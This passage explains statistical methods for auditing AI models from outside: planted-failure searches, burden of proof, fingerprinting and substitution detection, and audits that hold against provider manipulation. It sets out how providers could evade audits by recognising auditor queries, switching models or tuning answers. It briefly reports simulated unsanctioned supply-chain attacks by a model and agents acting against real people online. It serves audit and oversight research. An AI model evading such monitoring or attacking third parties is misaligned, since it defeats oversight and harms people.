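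The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. Experts had checked its output for 81 notes in 28 categories, such as housing and mental health. It agreed with them 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. Over 40 audits of up to 400 answers each, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weaker categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The same e-process found failures most often. A further test with simulated results for a bird image classifier showed similar trends.

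The speed of the search in these experiments is encouraging, but the weak areas were large. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 11 of the 28 categories (39%) were weak. Finding a failing group that makes up only 5% of use would be much harder. If the institute's search began with 40 random queries, it would have a 13% chance of drawing none from such a group.

### What a passed audit is worth

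If an auditor proves that the assistant fails on a group, the assistant isn't robust, however the auditor found the group. Finding no failing group supports robustness only if the search would probably have found one had it existed.

As in Kaur's example of a hostile search that finds nothing, how strongly a pass counts as evidence depends on how often the search catches assistants that have a failing group. Suppose an assistant with no failing group passes 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the assistant has no failing group by 9.5 if the search catches 90% of those that do, but by only about 1.4 if it catches 30%. The two audit reports could still be identical, with the same number of queries and the same evidence of 20.

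Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites if the search is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that it eventually settles on failing groups whenever any exist. A pass would then certify the system, but only in the limit as the search budget grows. Even some simple searches based on random sampling meet this condition, so an auditor can conclude little from it about a search of 40 queries. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness from weak audits and leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work.

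The institute could measure it by planting failures. A colleague could put a small program between the search team and the provider's endpoint to replace the assistant's answers on one secret topic with dangerous ones. The team would run its usual search without knowing the topic, or whether there was one. This requires no access to the model's weights. If the team found 18 of 20 planted failures, the institute could be 95% confident that its search catches at least 72% of failures like these. A pass would then multiply the odds that the assistant is sound by at least 3.4.

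The result applies only to failures like the planted ones, and the colleague can plant only failures that somebody has thought of. A team that always finds errors about children's doses may never ask about doses in grains. It would help to have outsiders choose the topics and to base some of them on failures that earlier audits missed. The institute should also publish how many failures it planted, how many it missed, and how many queries each search was allowed, because a search that succeeds with 1,000 queries may fail with 100.

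If an assistant is very accurate, the institute can rule out weak groups without searching for them. A group that makes up at least 5% of use and scores below 80% must produce failures on more than 1% of all queries. So if the institute draws 299 queries at random from real use and finds no failures, it can rule out every such group with 95% confidence, including groups nobody has thought of. This doesn't work for a system like the one that read hospital notes, which disagreed with the experts 12% of the time.

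### Who has to prove what?

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who carries the burden of proof, as Cen and Alur argued about New York's hiring law. They suggest reversing the usual presumption in cases where it puts too heavy a burden on the auditor.

In the institute's audit, the provider has promised a failure rate of at most 1%. If the institute presumes that the promise is true, it objects at 16 or more failures in 1,000 random queries. If it presumes that the promise is false, it clears the assistant only at four or fewer. The presumption therefore decides the outcome when there are five to 15 failures. With the second presumption, even an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 44% chance of being cleared, and the institute would need more than 3,000 queries to raise that to 95%.

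There are good reasons to presume that an assistant like this is unsafe. The provider has the conversation logs and can run millions of tests cheaply, while the institute can afford only 1,000. Wrongly clearing the assistant could affect 10 million conversations a day. But delaying a safe assistant deprives people of good advice, and a small provider may struggle to pay for the tests needed to prove its assistant safe.

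But reversing the null doesn't by itself move the burden to the provider. In a black-box audit, the institute sends and pays for the queries under either null. The provider carries the burden only if it loses something, such as permission to sell the assistant, when nobody proves the assistant safe.

A provider that has to prove safety also has a reason to submit only favorable audits. Suppose it repeatedly runs fresh audits on an assistant that fails slightly more than 1% of the time, and each audit has nearly a 5% chance of clearing the assistant by mistake. After 20 audits, the provider has up to a 64% chance of having at least one clean report to submit. A regulator that presumes models are unsafe should therefore make providers register every audit before it starts.

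It could also require an e-process against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. With an alternative of 0.5%, each safe answer multiplies the evidence by about 1.005 and each failure halves it. The provider could check the evidence at any time, but would need 595 safe answers in a row to reach 20, compared with 299 in a test of fixed size.

No number of safe answers can prove that an assistant never gives a dangerous dose, so a law that demanded such proof would in effect ban the assistant. A law that presumes assistants unsafe until shown otherwise is workable only if it specifies a failure rate, or a minimum score and group size. If a regulator accepts a passed search as proof, it also has to specify what share of planted failures the search must be able to find.

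## Is the model being served still the one that was tested?

Suppose the institute finishes its audit in March and clears the medicine assistant. The responses it tested depended on the assistant's configuration, which consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters, the effort setting, sampling settings such as temperature, and the software and hardware that ran the model. If the provider later changes any of these, even under the same model name, the probability of a dangerous answer may change, and the March figures may no longer be accurate.

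The weights can stay the same while the behavior changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Hardware has a smaller effect. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the probabilities calculated for the same prompt. A provider may also save money by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization).

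### Results from another configuration

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and hadn't released to the public. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the leaderboard added it.

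A safety test can have the same problem. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real targets rely on. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes those classifiers as one layer of protection, alongside refusals trained into the model and later detection of misuse.

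The attack rate in that test therefore helps to show what the model might do if the classifiers failed, which is a good reason to switch them off for the test. It is not the rate for the public service. Finding that rate would require rerunning the simulation on the public configuration, because the classifiers might stop nearly all of these attacks or very few.

AISI gave a similar warning after an incident in its own cyber tests. It found that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that the configurations involved were not commercially available.

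### A change of habit or a loss of ability?

An auditor who tests the same service twice can still misread the difference between the results. For their 2023 paper *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

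Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A model that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, scores 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, for an average of 50%. A model with the opposite habit also averages 50%. A test made only of primes gives the first model 97.6% and the second 2.4%, even though neither can tell a prime from a composite.

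Performance on this prompt did fall, although the critics had described all the versions as equally awful. In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, and the March version scored 84% on the mixture while the June version scored 51%. They also read eight of the March version's step-by-step answers, and seven reached the right conclusion. But the drop doesn't show that the model lost an ability. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a later talk, a slightly different prompt may be needed to bring the ability out.

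The prime numbers worked well for detecting a change in behavior but poorly for measuring a change in ability. To avoid the same mistake with medicines, the institute would need to include safe doses in its question bank as well as dangerous ones. If every dose in the bank is dangerous, an assistant that starts calling all doses dangerous will appear to have improved.

Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue, because developers were building on a service that changed every few months without documentation. Researchers have since developed several ways to detect such changes from outside.

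### Comparing two batches of answers

The most direct approach is to collect answers from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times, and test whether they could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Their preferred version lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The statistic then amounts to

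2 × (average distance between batches) − (average distance within batch 1) − (average distance within batch 2)

Suppose two March answers differ in 30 of their first 50 positions on average, two June answers also differ in 30, and a March answer differs from a June answer in 34. The statistic is twice 34 minus the sum of the two 30s, or 8. To see whether 8 is surprising, the auditor shuffles the month labels 1,000 times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled values are 8 or higher, the p-value is below 5% and the auditor concludes that something has changed.

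The auditor needs only text. In a later trial, *KBF* sent 250 queries to each side, asking for 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. The test raised one false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It is less good at detecting small changes. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models by retraining them slightly, adding noise or deleting weights. The test detected deletions reliably only once half of the weights were gone.

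### Watching the probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens (fragments of text), along with the token it chose. Chauvin and colleagues use these log-probabilities, which carry much more information per query than the text does. They send the single letter "x" as the prompt and request one token in reply.

They repeat this 10 times in each of the two periods and average each fragment's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a fragment's two averages, averaged over all fragments. Shuffling the labels gives a p-value, as in the previous method. The averaging matters because the log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so checking for exact equality would constantly raise false alarms.

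The statistic was higher for an altered copy than for an unchanged model 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions. With log-probabilities, an auditor could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights very little. Sending the prompt every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the prompts in Gao and colleagues' test.

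Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which they could confirm. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to their questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody knows the method's false-alarm rate in the field. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new server software.

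Limited access is the main obstacle. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 23% of responding endpoints returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 fragments of output from GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which blocked the one-fragment query there.

### Asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) needs only text. Fang and colleagues designed it for customers who buy access to a model through a reseller and suspect that the reseller is sending their requests to a cheaper model. The auditor can query both the reseller and the official service.

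The method uses questions about facts obscure enough that different models give different answers, but not so obscure that the same model's answer keeps changing. One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answer doesn't have to be correct. In tests on four models, each repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, and other models matched those answers 44–79% of the time.

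An audit works as follows.

1. Ask the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, then question it about them several times under different settings. Keep the questions that it always answers alike.
2. Ask the kept questions once more and count how often the official model now departs from its recorded answers. Calculate an upper limit on this rate, with 99% confidence.
3. Put the same questions to the suspect endpoint and count the departures. Object if that many would occur less than 5% of the time at the upper limit.

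Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on three of them (1.3%). The upper limit on that rate is 4.4%. If the true rate were 4.4%, about 4% of audits would find 16 or more differences, so the auditor objects at 16.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models. In their main result, KBF flagged all 155 "economically relevant" substitutions, in which the substitute is cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The 155 pairs reuse the same 16 models, so they are weaker evidence than 155 independent trials. By the zero-failure formula, 16 comparisons without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. Another 28 comparisons in September 2026, also without a false alarm, lower that limit to about 7%.

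The other 85 pairs were upgrades, where the substitute costs more than the advertised model. KBF missed 13 of those, because a stronger model can recall many of the facts that a weaker one can only just recall. A dishonest reseller has little reason to upgrade its customers, but the provider of the medicine assistant may well replace its model with a better one. The replacement could still invalidate the institute's results, and KBF might not detect it.

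Each audit used between 105 and 681 questions, sent ten per request. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about 67 cents, not counting the search for suitable questions. Across eleven resellers' platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of those 12 were labeled Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. On one platform, almost 48% of the answers from the endpoint labeled Opus 4.6 differed from the recorded answers.

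The institute suspects the official service itself and has no trusted copy to compare it with, but it can use its own March recording as the reference. A match in June is then evidence that the provider hasn't replaced the model since March, though not that the March model was the one the provider had advertised.

### Looking for answers that don't belong

A provider could also send only some requests, say one in ten, to a cheaper model. Most answers would still come from the advertised model, so averages would barely change. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

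The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising the copy finds each fragment of an answer. The surprisal of a fragment is minus the logarithm of its probability. Each answer gets a score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of fragment t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the copy would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If an answer has a total surprisal of 60 nats where the copy expects 40, with a standard deviation of 5, its z is 4.

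The auditor may not know what temperature the provider is using, and a higher temperature makes every answer more surprising. So the auditor tries many temperatures, picks the one at which the scores add up closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. For Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary user settings, the auditor objects if at least six of 200 answers do.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short check. No endpoint's false-alarm rate was above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the advertised one. With 10% substitution and 200 queries, the audit caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The queries for each audit cost less than 16 cents, and each audit also took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

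The hardest substitute to detect was the most closely related one, the previous release of the same model. The audit detected 10% substitution 33% of the time with short answers and 69% of the time with long ones. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the audit almost never detected it, even with 25% substitution and 400 queries.

API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model. An outside auditor could use it to check a company that rents out a public model, but would need the provider's cooperation to check a commercial assistant with secret weights.

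### How much variation should a test forgive?

Honest providers also adjust sampling temperatures, add instructions, penalise repeated words and move to new hardware, often without documenting the changes. A test that compares an endpoint with one fixed reference will treat all of these changes as evidence of substitution.

Fang and colleagues measured the problem on five models under six sets of conditions, which differed in temperature, the role given in the system prompt and whether the model received extra documents. They compared KBF with Gao and colleagues' test and three other methods: LLMmap, which uses eight fixed queries; IRIS, which uses random output; and ZeroPrint, which measures how answers shift when the auditor rewords a prompt.

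| Method | False alarms | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |

These figures come from KBF's designers, who had to adapt the other methods to the task. Model equality testing worked as intended in those 29 cases. It checks whether two endpoints give answers with the same probabilities, and after a change of settings they usually don't.

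An auditor who wants to allow such changes has to test a wider null hypothesis, that the endpoint is running the advertised model in some legitimate configuration. Mei and colleagues listed 16 to 19 configurations for each setting and simulated audits of the advertised model under each one. For each configuration, they found the count of odd answers that at most 5% of these audits would exceed, and they used the highest count as the threshold. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for every listed configuration, apart from simulation error.

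Leaving a configuration off the list can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues removed the configurations that penalise repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one setting. Another provider, which says in its documentation that it adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

A longer list of configurations also raises the threshold, so the test can miss real substitutions. With a wide list, Gao and colleagues' test never caught 10% substitution in Mei and colleagues' main comparisons. API-TAIL itself caught nothing in three of four settings when Mei and colleagues fixed the temperature instead of fitting it to the answers. Fang and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they replaced KBF's usual rule with a fixed margin above the reference's own error rate. A margin of one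 percentage point produced two false alarms in 16, margins of four to six points produced no errors, and a margin of ten points missed about 6% of substitutions.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models react unevenly to new settings. Its test asks a model to pick from a short list of options, repeats five such questions 50 times each, and compares how often the model picks each option. The test clearly separated 16 models from one another. The researchers then changed the settings but kept the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, including an instruction to answer in lowercase.

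How tolerant a test should be depends on what the auditor wants to know. A customer who has paid for an expensive model mostly cares about the weights. A safety auditor also cares about the system prompt, since deleting one sentence about overdoses could raise the failure rate. The institute could run both a tolerant test and a strict one. If only the strict test detects a difference, the provider has probably changed a setting, and if both do, the provider has more likely changed the model.

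### What a match leaves open

A match means only that the auditor didn't find enough difference to object, and with a small sample that is easily achieved.

A tolerant test also reports a match after any change it is built to ignore. KBF accepted all nine quantized endpoints that Fang and colleagues tried, some with only four bits per weight. A more sensitive, question-by-question comparison could distinguish three of five quantized versions of one model from the original. KBF also accepted models running inside coding agents, one of which adds about 30 kilobytes of instructions. This helps a customer identify the model behind an agent, but it also means that if the provider rewrote the medicine assistant's safety instructions, KBF would very likely still report a match.

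Fang and colleagues' substitutes were other commercial models or quite different members of the same family. If a provider lightly retrained its assistant to be more agreeable, the assistant would probably still give the same boiling points, but it might be more likely to approve a dose that a worried parent suggests.

The questions themselves are another limitation. Chemistry trivia won't set off a filter for hacking or biology requests, so it can't reveal where such requests go. Nor can a batch of 200 say much about rare substitution. If the provider sends 1% of its traffic to another model, the batch contains two of that model's answers on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. (A provider that recognises the test questions can also send those to the genuine model.)

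So a matching fingerprint in June isn't enough for the institute to assume its March failure rate still holds. It should also repeat some of its medicine questions. If the failure rate on those is unchanged and the fingerprint matches, the March result is a reasonable guide to June, within the limits of both samples.

Miao and colleagues note that an auditor who finds a mismatch through a black-box comparison can't tell whether the cause is a new model, an added search tool or some other software change. The institute should respond to a mismatch by investigating and retesting, and should be slow to accuse the provider of fraud.

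### How often should an auditor check?

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 43 years of combined observation, an average of 0.86 a year per endpoint. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint audited in March would have a 19% chance of changing by June and a 58% chance of changing within a year. The rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks averaged 2.2 suspected changes a year per endpoint. OpenAI had none in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 a year. The researchers counted only large jumps, so the rate including smaller changes may be higher.

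Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models over several months, and all still matched their original answers after seven weeks. By the ninth week, the largest Qwen model had drifted, with departures rising from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the official service showed the same shift. After 179 days, 10 of the 11 models they retested still matched. The exception was GLM-5, whose departures had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor can therefore reuse a set of questions for several weeks, but should check it against a trusted reference before relying on it for longer.

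The interval between checks determines how many people use a changed model before anyone notices. If the institute checks once a month and the provider changes the assistant at a random moment, the next check will come about 15 days later on average. At 10 million medicine conversations a day, that means about 150 million conversations with the changed model. Checking log-probabilities every hour could shorten the delay to about a day, if the provider makes them available.

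Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. Hourly tests at the 5% level would produce more than 400 false alarms a year, so Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The institute could instead use an e-process.

It makes sense to run a small check continuously, take a fingerprint about once a month, and repeat the safety tests whenever either one suggests the model has changed or the provider announces a new version. The institute should also take a fingerprint at the start and end of every audit. If the two fingerprints differ, its 1,000 answers may come from two different systems, and it shouldn't report a single failure rate for both.

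## What can be inferred if the provider can adapt its answers to the audit?

A provider that can tell which queries come from an auditor could answer them with a model that meets the rules and answer everyone else with one that doesn't. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on deceptive providers, defines an audit as manipulated if the auditor and a user would get different answers to at least one input. Providers often have the opportunity to manipulate an audit because regulators usually have to announce it in advance (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*).

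According to a Reuters report on internal Meta documents, carried in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), Meta staff repeated the searches that Japanese regulators were thought to be running in its public ad library and deleted the scam ads they found. Meta replied, in Techzine's *Meta didn't do all it could to fend off scam ads*, that ads removed from the library also disappear from its platforms.

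Suppose that before its audit the institute thinks there is an 80% chance that the medicine assistant is safe, a 15% chance that it is unsafe and the provider is answering honestly, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe and the provider is showing the institute a safe model. A long, clean audit nearly rules out the second possibility. But a clean record is equally likely under the first and third (the KL divergence between them, in the terms used earlier, is zero), so the odds between those two stay at 16 to 1. The probability that the assistant is safe can therefore rise to about 94% but no higher, however many queries the institute sends.

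Bad results are still informative, because a provider has little reason to show an auditor a worse model than its users get. To learn more from a clean result, the auditor needs either a limit on what the provider can do or evidence outside the provider's control.

### Holding the provider to its recorded answers

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a provider that answers the audit honestly but may switch models afterwards. The auditor can repeat its questions at any time, so the new model must give the same answers. The auditor also knows which family of models the provider uses. The provider can therefore switch only to a model in the version space, which is the set of models in that family that agree with every recorded answer.

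Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model in the version space. An ordinary estimate only has to be accurate for the model that was running during the audit.

They audit demographic parity, the difference in how often two groups get a favourable decision. Suppose the provider also sells a triage tool that reads a description of symptoms and decides whether the person should see a doctor that day. The institute wants to know how much more often the tool refers men than women. It knows that the tool is one of four candidates and how each candidate behaves.

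| Candidate | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refer | refer | refer | 0 points |
| B | refer | refer | don't refer | 4 points |
| C | refer | don't refer | refer | 30 points |
| D | don't refer | refer | refer | 32 points |

The institute will accept an error of up to 5 percentage points. It can therefore stop testing once the gaps of all the remaining candidates lie within a 10-point range, and report the midpoint of that range.

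Suppose the provider is running A. If the institute sends messages 1 and 3, the tool refers both people, which leaves A and C. The provider could switch to C after the audit and still repeat both recorded answers, but users would then get a tool with a 30-point gap. If the institute sends messages 1 and 2 instead, A and B remain. The institute can then report a 2-point gap and stop without finding out which is running, because a switch between them would hardly matter.

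Yan and Zhang define the number of queries an auditor needs in the worst case by a recursive formula:

Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over questions x of max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x), otherwise

V is the current version space. The formula describes a game in which the auditor picks a question and an opponent picks the least helpful answer that at least one candidate would give. In the example, an auditor who starts with message 3 may need three queries, because a referral leaves A, C and D, and no single further message is sure to finish the audit. Starting with message 1 or 2 takes at most two queries, and no single query is sure to be enough, so the formula gives 2. The institute might need three queries to identify the exact candidate.

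Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic procedure can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries than this. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can closely approximate that minimum when there are many candidates. Yan and Zhang therefore also provide a faster randomised method, which needs more queries by a factor that grows with the logarithms of the numbers of candidates and possible inputs.

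### How many random queries would be enough?

An auditor can also make an audit manipulation-proof by sampling at random. Yan and Zhang show that the number of queries it needs is at most of the order of

ln|H| / ε²

where |H| is the number of candidates in the family. An ordinary estimate needs only about 1/ε². The extra factor arises because the sample has to represent every candidate well at once. For any one candidate, the chance of an unrepresentative sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. With |H| candidates these chances add up, and the auditor has to enlarge the sample in proportion to ln|H| to compensate. Once the sample represents all of them, any two candidates that give the same answers to it must have nearly the same gap overall.

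A standard inequality gives the missing constants. For an error ε of 5 points and a 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample, (2/ε²) × ln(4|H|/0.05) queries per group are enough. This is about 3,500 queries for a single fixed model and about 14,600 for a family of a million. For the family of all possible settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, it is about nine trillion.

These figures are upper limits, and an auditor can manage with far fewer queries for some simple families of models. Linear classifiers, for example, add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. If the data are well behaved, an adaptive auditor needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features.

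But guaranteeing the result against a later switch can take far more queries than estimating the current value. Yan and Zhang give an example in which one group always gets the same answer and the tool could answer the other group's messages in any combination. If there are 10,000 such messages, 24 random ones are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% confidence, but a manipulation-proof estimate of the same accuracy takes at least 5,000.

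### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, take this example to its limit. They consider a model family so flexible that, for any combination of yes and no answers to all possible inputs, it contains a model that gives exactly those answers. The answer to one question then carries no information about the answer to any other. After the auditor has asked a set of questions S, the gaps that remain possible span a range of

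2 − (share of the first group's inputs in S + share of the second group's inputs in S)

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so a range of 2 means the auditor has ruled nothing out. If there are 10,000 possible messages from women and 10,000 from men, and the institute sends 500 of each, the range is still 1.9. To bring it down to 0.1, the 10 points allowed in the triage example, the institute would have to send 95% of the messages.

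The formula depends only on how many questions the auditor asks about each group, so no strategy for picking the questions, adaptive or not, can give a better guarantee than picking them at random. Godinot and colleagues call the theorem "No need to aim". They add that the same is true when the auditor doesn't know the provider's model family, because the auditor then has to allow for every possible function.

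The same reasoning applies to a failure rate. Suppose there are 10 million possible medicine questions and the institute has recorded safe answers to 1,000 of them. If the provider can switch to any model that repeats those answers, the new model's failure rate could be anything from zero to 99.99%.

The earlier result that 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% does not apply here, because it assumes that the provider settled on a model before the institute drew its questions. Under that assumption, a model that often fails would probably have failed on some of them. A provider that picks its model after seeing the questions can pick one that fails only on other questions.

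### How much does capacity matter?

A model family's capacity is, roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary answers. Godinot and colleagues illustrate its effect with a toy model that stores "yes" for a limited number of inputs and answers "no" to the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 300 in one group and 700 in the other, and the auditor queries a tenth of each group and gets only "no". If the model can store 100 entries, the possible gaps between the two groups' rates of "yes" still span a range of 0.48. If it can store 700, the range is 1.8, the same as for a model that can fit anything. In their simulations of audits with 100 queries, the best possible choice of questions did no better than a random one once the memory could hold more than 70% of the inputs.

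For real models, capacity is measured by giving the inputs random yes-or-no labels and checking how closely the best model in the family can match them. A score of 1 means the family can match any labels perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

They tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small trees) in 500 configurations. The data covered the exam results of 395 students, reoffending by 6,172 defendants, and the incomes of 22,268 adults. In each case they simulated an audit of a random tenth of the dataset and calculated the range of gaps consistent with the answers.

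The range grew with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data, the most flexible models had a capacity of 1 and a range of almost 2. On the reoffending data, no model had a capacity above 0.2, and the ranges were smaller. On the two larger datasets, the range was very small for linear models and simple neural networks.

The configurations that predicted best on those two datasets also had fairly low capacity, so a provider that only wanted an accurate model would often choose one that is easy to audit. But a dishonest provider could choose the most manipulable configuration instead, and in most cases this reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data.

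Godinot and colleagues conclude that no method can audit today's large models more efficiently than random sampling. Their theorem proves this only for model families that can fit any set of answers. They extend it to models that can fit any audit set while staying accurate elsewhere, but their published bound for these models is zero or negative when the auditor samples both groups at the same rate, so it rules nothing out in that case. Their experiments used small models and yes-or-no decisions. But a language model is far more flexible than any of these, and the provider can put other software around it, so the institute should assume that 1,000 recorded answers place almost no limit on the answers to other questions.

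Even with simple models, the evidence for adaptive questioning is mixed. In Yan and Zhang's experiments, their method left a smaller range than random sampling did for the same number of queries. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* that the method was never substantially better than random sampling on the reoffending data.

In that paper, Godinot and colleagues also question whether a provider can be expected to repeat every recorded answer, since honest providers retrain their models and some answers will change. They therefore modified the method to tolerate a few changed answers. This saved up to 400 queries, or about two thirds, for decision trees, but required about 50 more for linear models. An assistant that draws its words at random may not repeat its answers even if nothing has changed, so the auditor would have to compare probabilities.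 The more the auditor allows for chance, the more models remain in the version space.

### Answers too fair to be accurate

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a provider that gives auditors and users different answers during the audit. The auditor defends against this with what it already knows about the task. They call this knowledge the auditor's prior, and define it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. In their main version, the auditor has a private collection of cases with known correct answers, and a model belongs to the set if its error on those cases is below a threshold. The auditor then checks whether the answers it received are both fair and plausible.

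Suppose doctors have judged 1,000 cases for the institute, half from women and half from men. The triage tool that users get disagrees with the doctors on 100 cases and refers women 10 points less often than men. The provider has to change at least 50 answers to hide this gap completely from the institute. If the original answers in those 50 cases matched the doctors' judgments, the answers the institute sees disagree with the doctors on 150 cases, or 15%. The institute would catch the provider if it objects to error rates above 12%, but not if it allows 16%.

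The auditor has to keep its prior (its cases and their correct answers) private, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows the prior can always find answers that are both fair and plausible. The proof assumes that such answers exist, but if none did, the auditor could condemn the provider without asking it anything.

They also assume that the provider receives all the queries at once and recognises every one. This is the worst case for the auditor, because the provider can adjust all its answers together and the auditor can't choose later questions based on earlier answers. If the auditor sends its questions one at a time, the provider has to give its first answers before it knows which later answers must be consistent with them.

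Their theorem for the chance of detection uses two distances. One, δ, is the distance from the correct answers to the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. The other, τ, is the largest distance from the correct answers that the auditor will tolerate. If the correct answers are already perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor has no chance of detecting manipulation. If δ equals τ, detection is certain. Between these extremes, the chance depends on δ/τ and on the number of queries. When δ is a tenth of τ, it is about 20% with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000. (These figures follow from the geometry behind the theorem. The printed formula subtracts a term that it should add, and can give probabilities above 1.)

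The theorem assumes that every plausible model is equally likely. This favors the auditor too much, because with many queries, nearly all of these models are close to the limit of tolerable error, and a small change would push them over it. A provider whose real model is well within the limit can change many answers without exceeding it.

The experiments were less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict from census data whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and to recognise features such as smiles in celebrity photographs. They then manipulated the models' answers with four methods adapted from techniques for making models fairer. A provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups, and most of the methods could hide the original gap almost entirely.

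In a further test, they set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiles, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some of the gap at 5,000 cases. Smiles are easy to recognise, so a good model rarely disagrees with the labels and extra errors stand out. Employment is harder to predict, so an auditor has to tolerate more mistakes. Such a strict threshold would also wrongly flag an honest provider whose model was slightly worse than the best available. The theory excludes these false alarms by assuming that the honest model is always plausible.

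The method works only when looking compliant conflicts with being accurate, and in the institute's medicine audit it doesn't. A safe dose is also the correct answer, so a provider that showed the institute a safer model would make fewer errors, and δ would be zero. The institute could only notice that the assistant was doing suspiciously well, and to do that it would need to know how often the assistant fails its ordinary users.

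### Undisclosed accounts

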